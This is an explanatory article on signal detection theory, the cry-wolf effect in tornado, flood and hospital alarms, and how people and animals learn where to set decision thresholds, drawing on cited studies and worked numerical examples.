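Under a rule E. S. Page proposed in 1954, the deer adds up the log likelihood ratios of the sounds as they come in and runs when the total reaches a set level. The deer resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Otherwise, a long quiet morning would build up so much evidence of safety that the deer would be slow to notice a wolf at noon. With a d′ of 1 per sound and a level of 4, the deer gives one false alarm about every 168 sounds and detects a new wolf after about 8. Raising the level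 to 5 reduces false alarms to one every 465 sounds but delays detection to about 10.

False alarms therefore become rarer much faster than the delay grows. Making them ten times as rare adds between four and five sounds to the delay, however rare they already are. For a deer whose d′ per sound is 2, the same change adds only about one. If the deer also knows how often wolves arrive and how harmful each second of delay is, the best rule is to run when the posterior probability that a wolf *has already arrived* exceeds a fixed level.

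### Foragers that trust, doubt or check

Looking again usually takes time and energy. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) simulated foragers that could sometimes accept a penalty to take a second look. Each run placed 50 agents, 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators at random in a square area and lasted up to 750 time steps. The agents used energy constantly and died if they ran out of it or touched a predator. They identified the nearest object from a continuous signal and a label reading "food" or "predator". Szczecina varied the probability that the label was wrong from 0 to 50%.

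All agents combined the two clues into a probability that the object was food, but they followed one of three policies:

- Blind agents approached if food was more probable than a predator and moved away otherwise.
- Sceptical agents approached or moved away only if they were more than 65% sure, and otherwise took a step in a random direction.
- Verifying agents used the same 65% cut-off, but when they were less sure than that they stood still and paid energy for a more reliable observation.

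When at most 10% of labels were wrong, all three groups survived for about 700 steps on average over 20 runs. Blind agents lasted about 650 steps when 20% were wrong, but only about 200 at 50%. Sceptical agents declined more gradually, and verifying agents survived longest at every noise level. When Szczecina made predators 1.5 times as likely to be mislabelled, to imitate predators that disguise themselves, sceptical agents did about as badly as blind ones at the highest noise level. Verifying agents starved more often as labels got worse, because checking took time and energy, but they still lived longer and ate more than the others.

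Starvation kills an agent just as a predator does, though Szczecina describes it as a minor failure worth accepting to avoid predators. Checking helped because the agents lived longer before dying of either cause. If each check had used much more energy, checking could have shortened their lives.

Szczecina set the agents' policies by hand instead of having the agents learn them, though trained agents can learn when to stop looking. The 65% cut-off isn't based on how bad each error would be, either. A sceptical agent will approach an object even when it estimates almost a 35% chance that the object is a predator. By the rule L/(L + G), this makes sense only if being killed is less than twice as bad as missing a meal. The deer, for which one error is a hundred times as bad as the other, would turn away at a 1% chance of a predator.

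A second questionable choice partly makes up for this. The agents assume that food and predators are equally common, although food outnumbers predators by 150 to 20 at the start. Correcting for the true base rate lowers a 35% estimated chance of a predator to about 7%, which would be the right cut-off if death were about 14 times as bad as a missed meal. That ratio is more sensible, though accidental. The simulation gives good evidence that a second look can be worthwhile when labels are poor. It doesn't show how much an agent should check, because Szczecina never compared the 65% cut-off with the best one.

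### Watching the others

An animal in a group can get more evidence by watching its neighbours. If one of them runs, it may have noticed something. Kilpatrick (2026) points out in *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* that neighbours who stay put are informative too, since some of them would probably have run by now if there were a wolf.

In Kilpatrick's model, a lone animal adds up the logarithms of its likelihood ratios and flees when the total reaches a threshold, θ. (In McNamara and Trimmer's equation, θ is a probability.) With time measured in suitable units, the animal takes an average time of θ to flee from a real threat, and it flees from a harmless disturbance with probability e^−θ. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 doubles the average delay and reduces the false-alarm rate from 14% to 2%.

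If animals respond only to their neighbours' flight, false alarms can spread through the group. If each of 20 animals independently has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, there is a 43% chance that at least one flees from a harmless disturbance, and the others may follow. Each animal could raise its threshold for fleeing, but then the group would react more slowly to real attacks. In Kilpatrick's alternative, an animal lowers its estimate of the danger for as long as its neighbours stay still and raises it sharply when one leaves. After a long calm, one sudden flight is therefore often not enough to make the others follow. In a real attack, every animal has been collecting its own evidence and is already close to fleeing, so one departure makes the rest follow.

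The strength of this discount, α, ranges from 0, for animals that ignore stillness, to 1, where the neighbours' stillness would completely cancel the evidence that an animal gathers during a real attack. A stronger discount would outweigh that evidence and could keep the group from fleeing. For a group of 20 with the false-alarm rate of a lone animal, an α of 0.95 reduces the average time to the first flight from 1.77 to 0.95 time units. Pairs gain almost nothing, and at the same speed, two animals that interpret each other's stillness by Bayes' rule have slightly more false alarms than two that ignore it.

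Kilpatrick fitted the model to field data on wild sulphur mollies, small fish that dive and resurface in waves when a bird attacks. The shoals responded to 127 of 177 attacks by kiskadees and to 26 of 81 harmless flybys. Treated as a single observer, a shoal had a hit rate of 72%, a false-alarm rate of 32% and a d′ of about 1.0. Larger shoals were more likely to respond to attacks but not to flybys. A group that reacts only to flight and keeps a fixed threshold should have more false alarms as it grows, so the flat false-alarm rate is evidence against that account, although the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant.

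The fitted discount was 0.95, higher than Bayes' rule would give for any number of neighbours the fish could plausibly watch. This discount depends on an estimate that each shoal behaved like about 13.5 independent observers. Kilpatrick inferred that number from the spread of reaction times and notes that it would be lower if fish block each other's view, which would also lower the discount. The estimate of false alarms rests on only 26 independent groups of observations. The fish may well treat a calm neighbour as a sign of safety, but the evidence that they do so too strongly is weaker.

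## When false alarms weaken the response to real ones

In the optimal rule, each run from the wind uses a fixed amount of the deer's energy and doesn't affect whether it runs from the next wolf. This makes sense when the same animal judges the evidence and runs. But a forecaster who warns of a tornado depends on other people to take shelter. If people learn from needless warnings to ignore later ones, each false alarm also makes true alarms less useful. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he called.

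### What a false alarm costs when someone else must respond

Suppose a warning system has a d′ of 2, threats are present on 1% of occasions, and people act on alarms in proportion to how often they are true. If 5% of alarms are true, one person in 20 acts on each alarm. The share of threats that people act on is then the hit rate multiplied by the share of alarms that are true.

| Criterion | Threats that trigger an alarm | Alarms that are true | Threats that people act on |
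|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 0 (midpoint) | 84% | 5% | 4% |
| +1 | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| +1.5 | 31% | 33% | 10% |
| +2 | 16% | 54% | 9% |

When the criterion is at the midpoint, the system detects 84% of threats, but people act on only about 4% of all threats. Raising the criterion by one standard deviation means the system detects far fewer threats, yet people act on about 9%. The share of threats that people act on peaks just above 10%, when the criterion is about 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint.

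The midpoint was optimal, and β was 1, for the deer that gained 99 times as much from a justified run as it lost from a needless one. For a system that tries to get people to act on as many threats as possible, the best β is about 19, as if each false alarm did 19 times as much harm as it did to the deer. All the increase comes from lost responses to real threats, because the calculation ignores the effort people spend on needless responses.

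Raising the criterion recovers only a little of what is lost when people disbelieve alarms. With the criterion at the midpoint, people would act on 84% of threats if everyone obeyed every alarm.

The assumption of proportional response has some support. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites a 1995 experiment by James Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how probable they thought the danger was. An ideal observer facing the same stakes as the deer would instead act whenever the probability of a threat exceeded 1%, and so would obey every alarm from a system whose alarms are true 5% of the time.

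A crowd of ideal observers could still respond in proportion to how often an alarm is true. If each person needed a different probability of a real threat before responding, and these thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an alarm that was true 5% of the time would prompt only the 5% of people with the lowest thresholds to respond. Low compliance therefore doesn't by itself show that people have lost trust unreasonably, since some may have a lot to lose by responding.

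### Compliance and reliance

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, distinguish two ways of following an alarm system. Compliance means acting when there is an alarm, and reliance means not acting when there is none. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less.

Raising the criterion makes alarms more believable but silence less reassuring. In the example, moving the criterion from the midpoint to one standard deviation higher raises the probability of a threat when there is no alarm from about 0.2% to 0.5%. People may also find silence more reassuring than they should. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada on evacuation advice. Frequent advice increased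 evacuation at first, but the benefit faded, and participants who were used to frequent advice tended to stay put when none came.

In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear were generally weaker the second time. The experiments did not test whether a cancelled threat also reduces protective action, because the volunteers could do nothing to avoid the shock.

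Wiczorek and Meyer measured how people acted on automated advice. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an automated adviser. Half of the products were faulty. One adviser had a d′ of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time, and the other had a d′ of 1.05 and was right 70% of the time. They designed the task to give the students a d′ of about 1.7, between those of the two advisers. Students used the better adviser too little, but they used it more and performed better with it when they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

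Students also used the weaker adviser, which Wiczorek and Meyer regard as misuse. But weak advice is still useful if its errors are unrelated to the user's own. A student with a d′ of 1.7 should move the criterion by about 0.5 in the direction the weaker adviser suggests, and by about 1.3 for the better one. Using the weak advice would be a mistake only if the student gave it too much weight. The experiment is only indirect evidence about crying wolf, because both advisers made as many misses as false alarms, and faults were far more common than most dangers are.

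Studies of drivers give mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that when the errors included false alarms, participants ignored the warning sounds in both the more and the less reliable conditions. It cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system also relied on it less and so were less affected when it missed a hazard.

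Hospital monitors produce false alarms on a much larger scale. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent, from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, about 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when there had been more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but the nurses may also have been slower because they were busier at those times. Some of the delay may be sensible too, since a nurse has less reason to hurry to a monitor that keeps giving false alarms.

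### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after adjusting for other differences.

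This is the strongest evidence that the effect kills people, but it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may have other features that make tornadoes deadlier, and they could control only for the features they measured.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have taken any protective action where a larger share of their county's recent warnings had been false. The odds were an estimated 18% lower, or about that, when the share was ten percentage points higher. But everyone interviewed about an event had the same county figure, so there were only 17 places to compare, and just 11% of the households sampled took part.

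The people interviewed also seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings were false in most areas. Their answers didn't predict whether they took action. Some of the gap between the ratings and the actual rate may come from what people count as a false alarm. About 41% described one as a justified warning that didn't come true, and 35% as a warning without good cause. Someone who sees a violent storm pass without a tornado may think the warning was right, even though it is a false alarm in the official statistics.

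Lim and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false warnings in a county didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take action, as were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps both groups paid more attention to warnings.

The surveys could easily have missed an effect of actual false alarms. On average, 87% to 88% of warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and for about 30% of respondents the figure was 100%. A county can reach 100% with only one or two warnings in five years, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often its residents have heard a false alarm, and such noise tends to hide any effect.

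False alarms could also do harm by delaying people's response, even if everyone eventually takes shelter. Asking only whether people acted can miss this delay. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather warnings, told NPR Illinois (*Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?*, 2026) that the cry-wolf effect is smaller than one would expect. But he also said that people check a warning by looking outside or searching social media, which leaves them less time to find shelter. False alarms might make people spend longer checking.

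### When forecasters raised the threshold

The US National Weather Service appears to have raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Brooks and Correia (2018) found in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance in 2011 but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. The share of warnings that were false also fell, while d′ stayed about the same. Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters were responding to calls for fewer false alarms. Shorter warnings, typically 30 minutes instead of 45, also contributed to the drop in detection.

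This change probably did not make more people take shelter. Just before it, forecasters warned of about two thirds of tornadoes, and three quarters of the warnings were false. If the share of warnings people heeded had matched the share that were true, they would have acted on about one tornado in six. Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in 10% of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning. If so, with the same d′ and warnings for half of tornadoes, about 68% of warnings would be false, and people would still act on about one tornado in six. Raising the criterion more than doubled the response in the earlier example because threats there were much rarer and the system started with a much larger share of false alarms.

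Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded from casualty data that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. The change may not have done much harm. Most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak. For tornadoes with advance warning, the average notice fell from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes, but an earlier study by Simmons and Sutter found that notice beyond 15 minutes reduced deaths little or no further.

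Official targets can make such a change look like partial success. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the agency met its false-alarm target in 9 of 12 years after 2011 but consistently missed its targets for detection and advance notice. At a given d′, forecasters can improve the false-alarm figure by warning less often. A target for d′ would reward them only for distinguishing tornadoes from harmless storms more accurately.

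### Flood warnings in Japan

Kotani and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect in the 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, deaths, injuries and property losses were higher where a larger share of flood warnings was false. They estimated a 99.7% probability that the relationship with deaths was positive.

That figure is much less certain than it appears. Kotani and colleagues had data on false alarms for only four prefectures and assigned each municipality its prefecture's value. Any other difference between the four prefectures could therefore look like an effect of false alarms. The data also came from warnings during the 2018 floods, so they had to assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate. Injuries were lower where warnings missed more floods, which is another reason to suspect that other differences between the prefectures affected injuries.

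Two surveys of residents give conflicting results. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 people in Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, after a heavy-rain warning in 2023. Those who had thought false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in the Kyushu region and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

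In Kyushu, as in both American surveys, people's beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the actual figures, so forecasters who reduce false alarms can't count on the public to notice. Residents also reported feeling more pleased and at ease after a false alarm, and the link between perceived false alarms and staying at home was weaker among those with positive feelings. Watanabe and colleagues suggest encouraging people to treat a false alarm as an evacuation drill. Their survey doesn't test whether this would work, since people who are relaxed about false alarms may differ in other ways from people who resent them.

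### Animals that ignore unreliable callers

Some animals learn which of their neighbours give reliable alarms. In a 2001 field experiment, James Hare and Brent Atkins played young ground squirrels the alarm calls of different individuals, pairing only some callers with the appearance of a predator. The squirrels were later more watchful when they heard those callers than when they heard the others.

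Many animals also listen to the alarm calls of other species, and a caller with a well-set threshold can still give too many false alarms for a listener with different gains and losses from fleeing. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, report that less vulnerable species seem less likely to heed more vulnerable ones for this reason. Suppose a small bird has the same gains and losses as the deer and calls at the midpoint, so that 5% of its calls are true. A larger bird that gains only ten times as much from a justified flight as it loses from a needless one should flee only if the probability of danger exceeds 9%, so it should ignore the small bird's calls unless it has other evidence of danger.

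Animals can also respond to some of a caller's alarms and not others. Hornbills respond to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but not to their calls for leopards, which rarely do.

In Turner and colleagues' model, the most useful calls come from species about as vulnerable as the listener, even though these callers make more errors in total. If both species are in serious danger, the caller sets a low threshold and makes many false alarms but few misses, which suits the listener.

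### Graded alarms, stated probabilities and better evidence

An alarm that is either on or off sounds the same whether the evidence barely crosses the threshold or far exceeds it, so it discards information. A graded alarm keeps some of that information by using different signals for weaker and stronger evidence. In the worked example, people act on 9% of threats when the alarm has a single criterion at +1. Suppose the system instead gives a lower alarm between +1 and +2 and a higher one above +2. About 14% of lower alarms and 54% of higher ones are true, and people who respond in proportion to these rates act on 13% of threats, even though alarms are no more frequent. If the system always announced the exact probability of a threat, they would act on about 16%.

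A lower-level alarm can also call for a smaller response. Many people who wouldn't go to a shelter for a 14% chance of a tornado might put on their shoes and keep the radio on.

The Weather Service already grades its warnings by expected damage. According to NPR Illinois, a warning can carry a "considerable" or "catastrophic" tag, and certain tags trigger alerts on mobile phones. The tags indicate how much people could lose but not how likely the event is, and the optimal rule requires both. Grades also depend on the quality of the evidence. On 13 August 2026, a storm heavily damaged trees in the Illinois cities of Bloomington and Normal under a basic warning with no tag. Forecasters added the "considerable" tag only as the storm moved further east.

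Stating a probability lets people apply their own thresholds for acting. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this by asking participants to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and followed warnings more when a probability was included. The experiment's evidence on false alarms is weaker. PreventionWeb describes it as the first evidence that false alarms reduce compliance with weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues note that lowering the share of false alarms had no significant effect. Both can be right if only large differences in that share matter. The participants also had much less to lose than people in the path of a storm.

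Better sensitivity helps far more than moving the criterion. If d′ rises from 2 to 3 in the worked example and the false-alarm rate stays at 2.3%, the system detects 84% of threats instead of 50%, and 27% of its alarms are true instead of 18%. People then act on 23% of threats instead of 9%. With the best criterion for a d′ of 3, they act on about 40%.

Kotani and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2017, the share of floods in Japan with a warning rose from 80% to 95%, while the share of warnings that were true rose from 17% to 41%. Lowering the warning threshold alone would have caught more floods, but a smaller share of warnings would have been true. More frequent floods could explain part of the improvement, but the Japan Meteorological Agency had also adopted better measures of how rain builds up on the ground and in rivers. If the share of warnings people acted on matched the share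 that were true, they would have acted on warnings for 14% of floods in 2012 and 39% in 2017.

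## How people and animals learn where to set the threshold

A deer doesn't know the base rate, the payoffs or its own d′, so it can't calculate the optimal threshold and has to set one based on what happened after earlier rustles. Psychologists study this learning by rewarding one correct answer more than another, or by making one stimulus more common, and then measuring how far the threshold moves.

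People usually move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) summarises decades of experiments on this, including work by Green and Swets and by W. Todd Maddox. People fall short of the optimum when the rewards are unequal. They come closer when the base rates are unequal, but often still fall short.

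People fall furthest short of the optimal threshold when they are rushed. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011) told people in advance which of two answers would pay more, and made them respond within a quarter of a second of a signal. When the signal came before they had any evidence, they should always have chosen the better-paid answer, but they often chose the other. With more time, they came close to the optimum.

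Animals sometimes shift their criteria further than is optimal. Gao and colleagues describe two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots for one or two drops of juice and overshot very slightly. Koß and colleagues also cite an experiment in which animals given unequal rewards moved their criteria past the optimum.

### Misjudged chances and rewards

Someone who applies the optimal rule to the wrong probabilities or rewards will set the wrong criterion. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017) report in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments* a proposal by Ackermann and Landy that people shift their criterion too little because they distort both probabilities and rewards.

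Suppose a correct "A" earns three cents and a correct "B" earns one, the two are equally common, and d′ is 1. The best criterion is ln 3, or 1.10 standard deviations from the midpoint. But if the subjective value of money grows with its square root, three cents feels only 1.73 times as good as one, and the person will aim for 0.55. Misjudged base rates have a similar effect. If the payoffs are equal and one category occurs 25% of the time, the best criterion is again 1.10, but someone who thinks it occurs 30% of the time will aim for 0.85.

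Zhu and Erlich (2021), in *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward*, looked for this kind of distortion in seven rats. Each rat heard a tone and poked its nose into one of two ports to indicate whether the tone was above or below 8 kHz. On about half the trials, lights flashed on one side, and a correct choice there earned 5 to 25 times the usual amount of water. The flashes gave no information about the tone, but a rat that was unsure should have chosen the flashing side because of the larger reward.

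The rats gambled too little, and on average they earned 83% of what an ideal observer with the same hearing would have earned. Zhu and Erlich fitted a model in which the value of a reward is its size raised to some power, and the median estimate of that power was 0.30. By this estimate, a reward five times as large is worth only 1.6 times as much to the rat. The rat will then choose the side with the smaller reward once it is 62% sure that side is correct, although it should wait until it is 83% sure.

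This is weak evidence that misjudged rewards were the main problem. The 95% interval for the power runs from 0.04 to 1.39, and the model fitted some rats badly. A rat that undervalues large rewards should still shift most when the tone is ambiguous. Several rats instead shifted towards the flashes by a similar amount whatever the tone, as if they sometimes ignored it. One rat earned 75% of the maximum, and all of its loss came from such lapses. Zhu and Erlich adjusted the difficulty and the size of the bonus for each rat until the flashes had an effect, so rats in general may shift even less.

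### A payoff curve with a flat top

People may also stop adjusting because they lose so little by being slightly wrong. With a base rate of 1%, a d′ of 2 and a loss of 10,000 calories per miss, the deer loses an average of 32.4 calories per rustle at the best criterion and 33.4 at a criterion 0.2 standard deviations away. Much of the loss comes from rare, disastrous misses, so the average varies widely by chance. The deer would have to try each criterion on more than a million rustles to tell reliably which was better.

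The payoff curve is also flat in the laboratory task that pays three cents for "A" and one for "B", and a misplaced criterion reduces earnings less there. A person who moves the criterion only halfway to the optimum earns 98% of the maximum.

The earnings curve is flat near its peak, which explains why people set the cutoff imprecisely but not why they tend to shift it too little. A hill-climbing model from Busemeyer and Myung may explain the bias. In the model, people change the cutoff a little at a time and keep going while their earnings improve. Someone who starts at the midpoint and stops when the slope becomes too gentle to notice will stop short of the peak. The model also predicts that people will do better where the curve is steeper, and they do come closer to the optimum at a d′ of about 2 than at a d′ of 1, where the curve bends about half as sharply.

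But the flatness of the payoff curve can't explain why people adjust better to base rates than to payoffs. If "A" is three times as common as "B" and each correct answer earns two cents, the payoff curve is the same as when "A" and "B" are equally common and a correct "A" earns three cents and a correct "B" earns one. Someone who learns by hill climbing should therefore settle on the same threshold in both tasks.

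People may want to be right as well as to earn money, and the two goals conflict only when the payoffs are unequal. In the three-cent task, a person using the criterion that earns the most money is right 61% of the time, compared with 69% for a criterion at the midpoint. People usually settle between the two. Maddox and Bohil, in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, found that the type of feedback changes how much weight people give to accuracy. A display that marks every error as wrong may therefore cause part of the shortfall.

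### Moving the criterion after each outcome

People and animals may follow a simpler rule than searching for the threshold with the best payoff, and so settle on a different one. The mathematician Mark Kac proposed such a rule in the 1960s, and Dorfman and Biderman developed it in 1971. In Kac's version, the observer changes the threshold only after errors, raising it by a fixed step after a false alarm and lowering it by the same step after a miss.

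Suppose the deer starts at the midpoint and uses steps of 0.1. It runs from a gust of wind, so its criterion rises to 0.1. It ignores the next gust, and the criterion stays there. Then it ignores a faint sound that turns out to be a wolf, escapes anyway, and lowers its criterion to 0 again. (The rule assumes that the deer always finds out what made the noise, even after it has run.)

The criterion stops drifting when steps up are as frequent as steps down, which means that false alarms are as frequent as misses:

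(1 − p) × FA = p × (1 − H)

The deer runs from a share p × H + (1 − p) × FA of all rustles. When false alarms are as frequent as misses, the second term equals p × (1 − H) and the sum is p, so the deer runs exactly as often as wolves come. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching and have also seen it in people who get feedback. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, the criterion settles about 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint. The deer then misses 68% of wolves and loses 69 calories per rustle, more than twice the minimum.

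This rule responds to base rates but ignores payoffs, and people show a milder form of this pattern. Dorfman and Biderman's general version allows a different step after each of the four outcomes, so the deer could make its steps proportional to the harm. If wolves cause 10% of rustles and a miss moves the criterion 99 times as far as a false alarm, the criterion settles at −0.78, which is much better but still well short of the optimum of −1.20. The rule falls short because it counts every error, including misses of signals so faint that no small change of criterion would have prevented them. The best criterion depends only on the cases close to it, since a small change would affect no others.

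Ido Erev's cutoff reinforcement learning model (1998) replaces the single moving criterion with a list of possible ones. Each has a strength, and the observer picks one at random with a probability proportional to its strength. The payoff adds to the strength of the chosen criterion and, to a lesser extent, its neighbours, while old strengths fade. Leaving out the neighbours and the fading, if there are three criteria with strengths of 10 each and the observer picks one and earns 2, its strength rises to 12 out of a total of 32, and its chance of being picked next time rises from 33% to 37.5%. Where the payoff curve is flat near its peak, many criteria earn almost the same, so their strengths separate slowly and the observer keeps using poor ones.

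### Learning only from rewards

In many animal experiments, a correct response earns food only some of the time, so the animal can't tell an error from a correct response that went unrewarded. Koß and colleagues therefore find it more plausible that animals learn from rewards than from errors. If an animal followed the obvious rule of moving its criterion after each reward to make the rewarded response more likely, it would end up making only one response. Each reward for that response would make it more frequent and so lead to more rewards for it.

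Stüttgen, Kasties and colleagues (2013) prevented this in *Suboptimal criterion setting in a perceptual choice task with asymmetric reinforcement* by adding a leak. On every trial, the criterion first moves a small percentage of the way back to its neutral position, then shifts if there was a reward. It settles where these two movements cancel out on average.

One experiment tested the rule on four pigeons, in a task where the rule and reward maximisation lead to different predictions. The pigeons sorted six shades of grey into two categories. Correct responses to five of the shades earned food half the time, and correct responses to the sixth never did. If neighbouring shades are one standard deviation apart and the unrewarded shade is next to the category boundary, the best criterion moves by about 0.5 standard deviations. If the unrewarded shade is at the far end of the scale, the best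 criterion moves by only 0.02, because the bird would hardly ever confuse that shade with one from the other category.

The pigeons did the opposite, showing a larger bias the further the unrewarded shade was from the boundary. The leaky rule predicts this because a bird with a neutral criterion gets the extreme shade right 99% of the time and the shade beside the boundary only 69% of the time, so it loses more food when the extreme shade is no longer rewarded. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that animals can follow rewards without maximising them, since a flat payoff curve would make the birds imprecise but wouldn't reverse the order of their biases.

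### The matching law

Animals that choose repeatedly between two options often divide their choices in the same proportion as the rewards they have received. Richard Herrnstein described this matching law in 1961. Under this law, a pigeon that got 30 of its last 40 rewards from the left key would peck that key about 75% of the time. Animals often respond less strongly than this, so later researchers raised the ratio of rewards to a power *a*, which is usually below 1. If *a* is 0.5, a reward ratio of 3 to 1 gives a choice ratio of 1.73 to 1, or 63% for the left key.

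Davison and Tustin extended the law in 1978 to stimuli that are hard to tell apart. They applied it separately to each stimulus and added a term for how distinguishable the two are. For a rat that has to classify tones as high or low and has no other bias, the law is

log odds of answering "high" to a high tone = a × ln(reward ratio) + D

log odds of answering "high" to a low tone = a × ln(reward ratio) − D

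The reward ratio is the number of rewards the rat has received for "high" divided by the number for "low", and D grows as the tones become easier to tell apart. With a D of 1.5 and equal rewards, the rat answers "high" to 82% of high tones and 18% of low ones. If "high" has earned four times as many rewards as "low" and a is 0.5, the log odds of answering "high" rise by 0.69 for both tones, and the percentages become 90% and 31%. Both rates also rise when an observer lowers a criterion.

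Koß and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent if the curves for the two tones have a slightly different bell shape, called logistic. With equal spreads, the criterion is then

c = −a × ln(reward ratio)

The formula does not include the best possible payoff. Suppose the tones are equally common, D is 1.5, and a correct "low" earns water 50% of the time and a correct "high" 10% of the time. The criterion that earns the most water is 1.4 on the logistic scale. Following this formula, a rat with an a of 0.5 settles at 1.0, below the optimum, and one with an a of 0.7 settles at 1.6, above it. Both earn more than 99% of the maximum, so neither has much to gain by changing.

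### A rule that ends in matching

Davison and Tustin's law describes where an animal ends up but not how it gets there. The earlier trial-by-trial rules end up somewhere else. Koß and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the law to find steps that would lead to it. In their model, the criterion moves only after a reward, and the size of the step depends on where the criterion already is:

after a reward for "low", c rises by Δ/(1 + e^(c/a))

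after a reward for "high", c falls by Δ/(1 + e^(−c/a))

where Δ is the largest possible step. The table follows this rule, with Δ at 1 and a at 0.5, and the leaky rule, with a 10% leak and a step of 0.2, through the same four trials.

| Outcome | Criterion, leaky rule | Criterion, Koß and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for "low" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reward for "low" | 0.38 | 0.77 |
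| No reward | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Reward for "high" | 0.11 | −0.05 |

Under the new rule, the second reward for "low" moves the criterion only about half as far as the first, and the reward for "high" moves it back much further. These changes in step size keep the criterion from drifting without limit, even without a leak. At a criterion of 1.0, a reward for "high" moves it about 7.4 times as far as a reward for "low". The rat in the earlier example gets 7.4 times as many rewards for "low" as for "high" at that criterion, so the movements cancel and the criterion settles there.

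Koß and colleagues fitted the model to four rats that had to tell apart two bursts of noise. The chance of a reward for each correct response changed every five days. The model fitted all four rats better than the leaky rule and better than an earlier attempt to build in the matching law. The estimates of *a* ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. But the model didn't reproduce one rat's overshoot just after the rewards changed. It also shares a weakness with the matching law, because *a* can differ between two experiments with the same animal. Researchers can measure *a* afterwards but can't yet predict it, so they can't use the model to predict whether an animal will shift too little or too far.

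### Surprising rewards and relative rewards

In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) tested which outcomes move the criterion. Four rats classified chords as high or low in sessions of about 500 trials, and each set of conditions usually lasted ten sessions. In the "rich" conditions, every correct response earned water. In the "lean" conditions, rewards were half as frequent but split between the two responses in the same proportion as in the rich conditions.

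The rats learned from rewards and almost ignored their absence. In a statistical model of their choices, a reward on the previous trial had a weight of 0.43, while a missing reward had a weight of −0.08. Rewards also moved the criterion further after chords near the category boundary than after chords that were easy to classify. This makes sense if the rats learned more from rewards they didn't expect. Learning this way also corrects the fault that misled the pigeons in 2013, because rewards for easy stimuli have little influence, and those rewards give little information about where the boundary should be.

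The criterion moved by about the same amount in the rich conditions (0.41 and 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the direction) as in the lean ones (0.51 and 0.53). The study had only four rats, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the amounts are equal. But a model in which only the relative frequency of rewards matters also fitted the trial-by-trial choices better. The researchers obtained it by letting the leak act only after rewarded trials, so long stretches without a reward no longer pull the criterion back. This model also fitted best for four pigeons that classified shades of grey for food.

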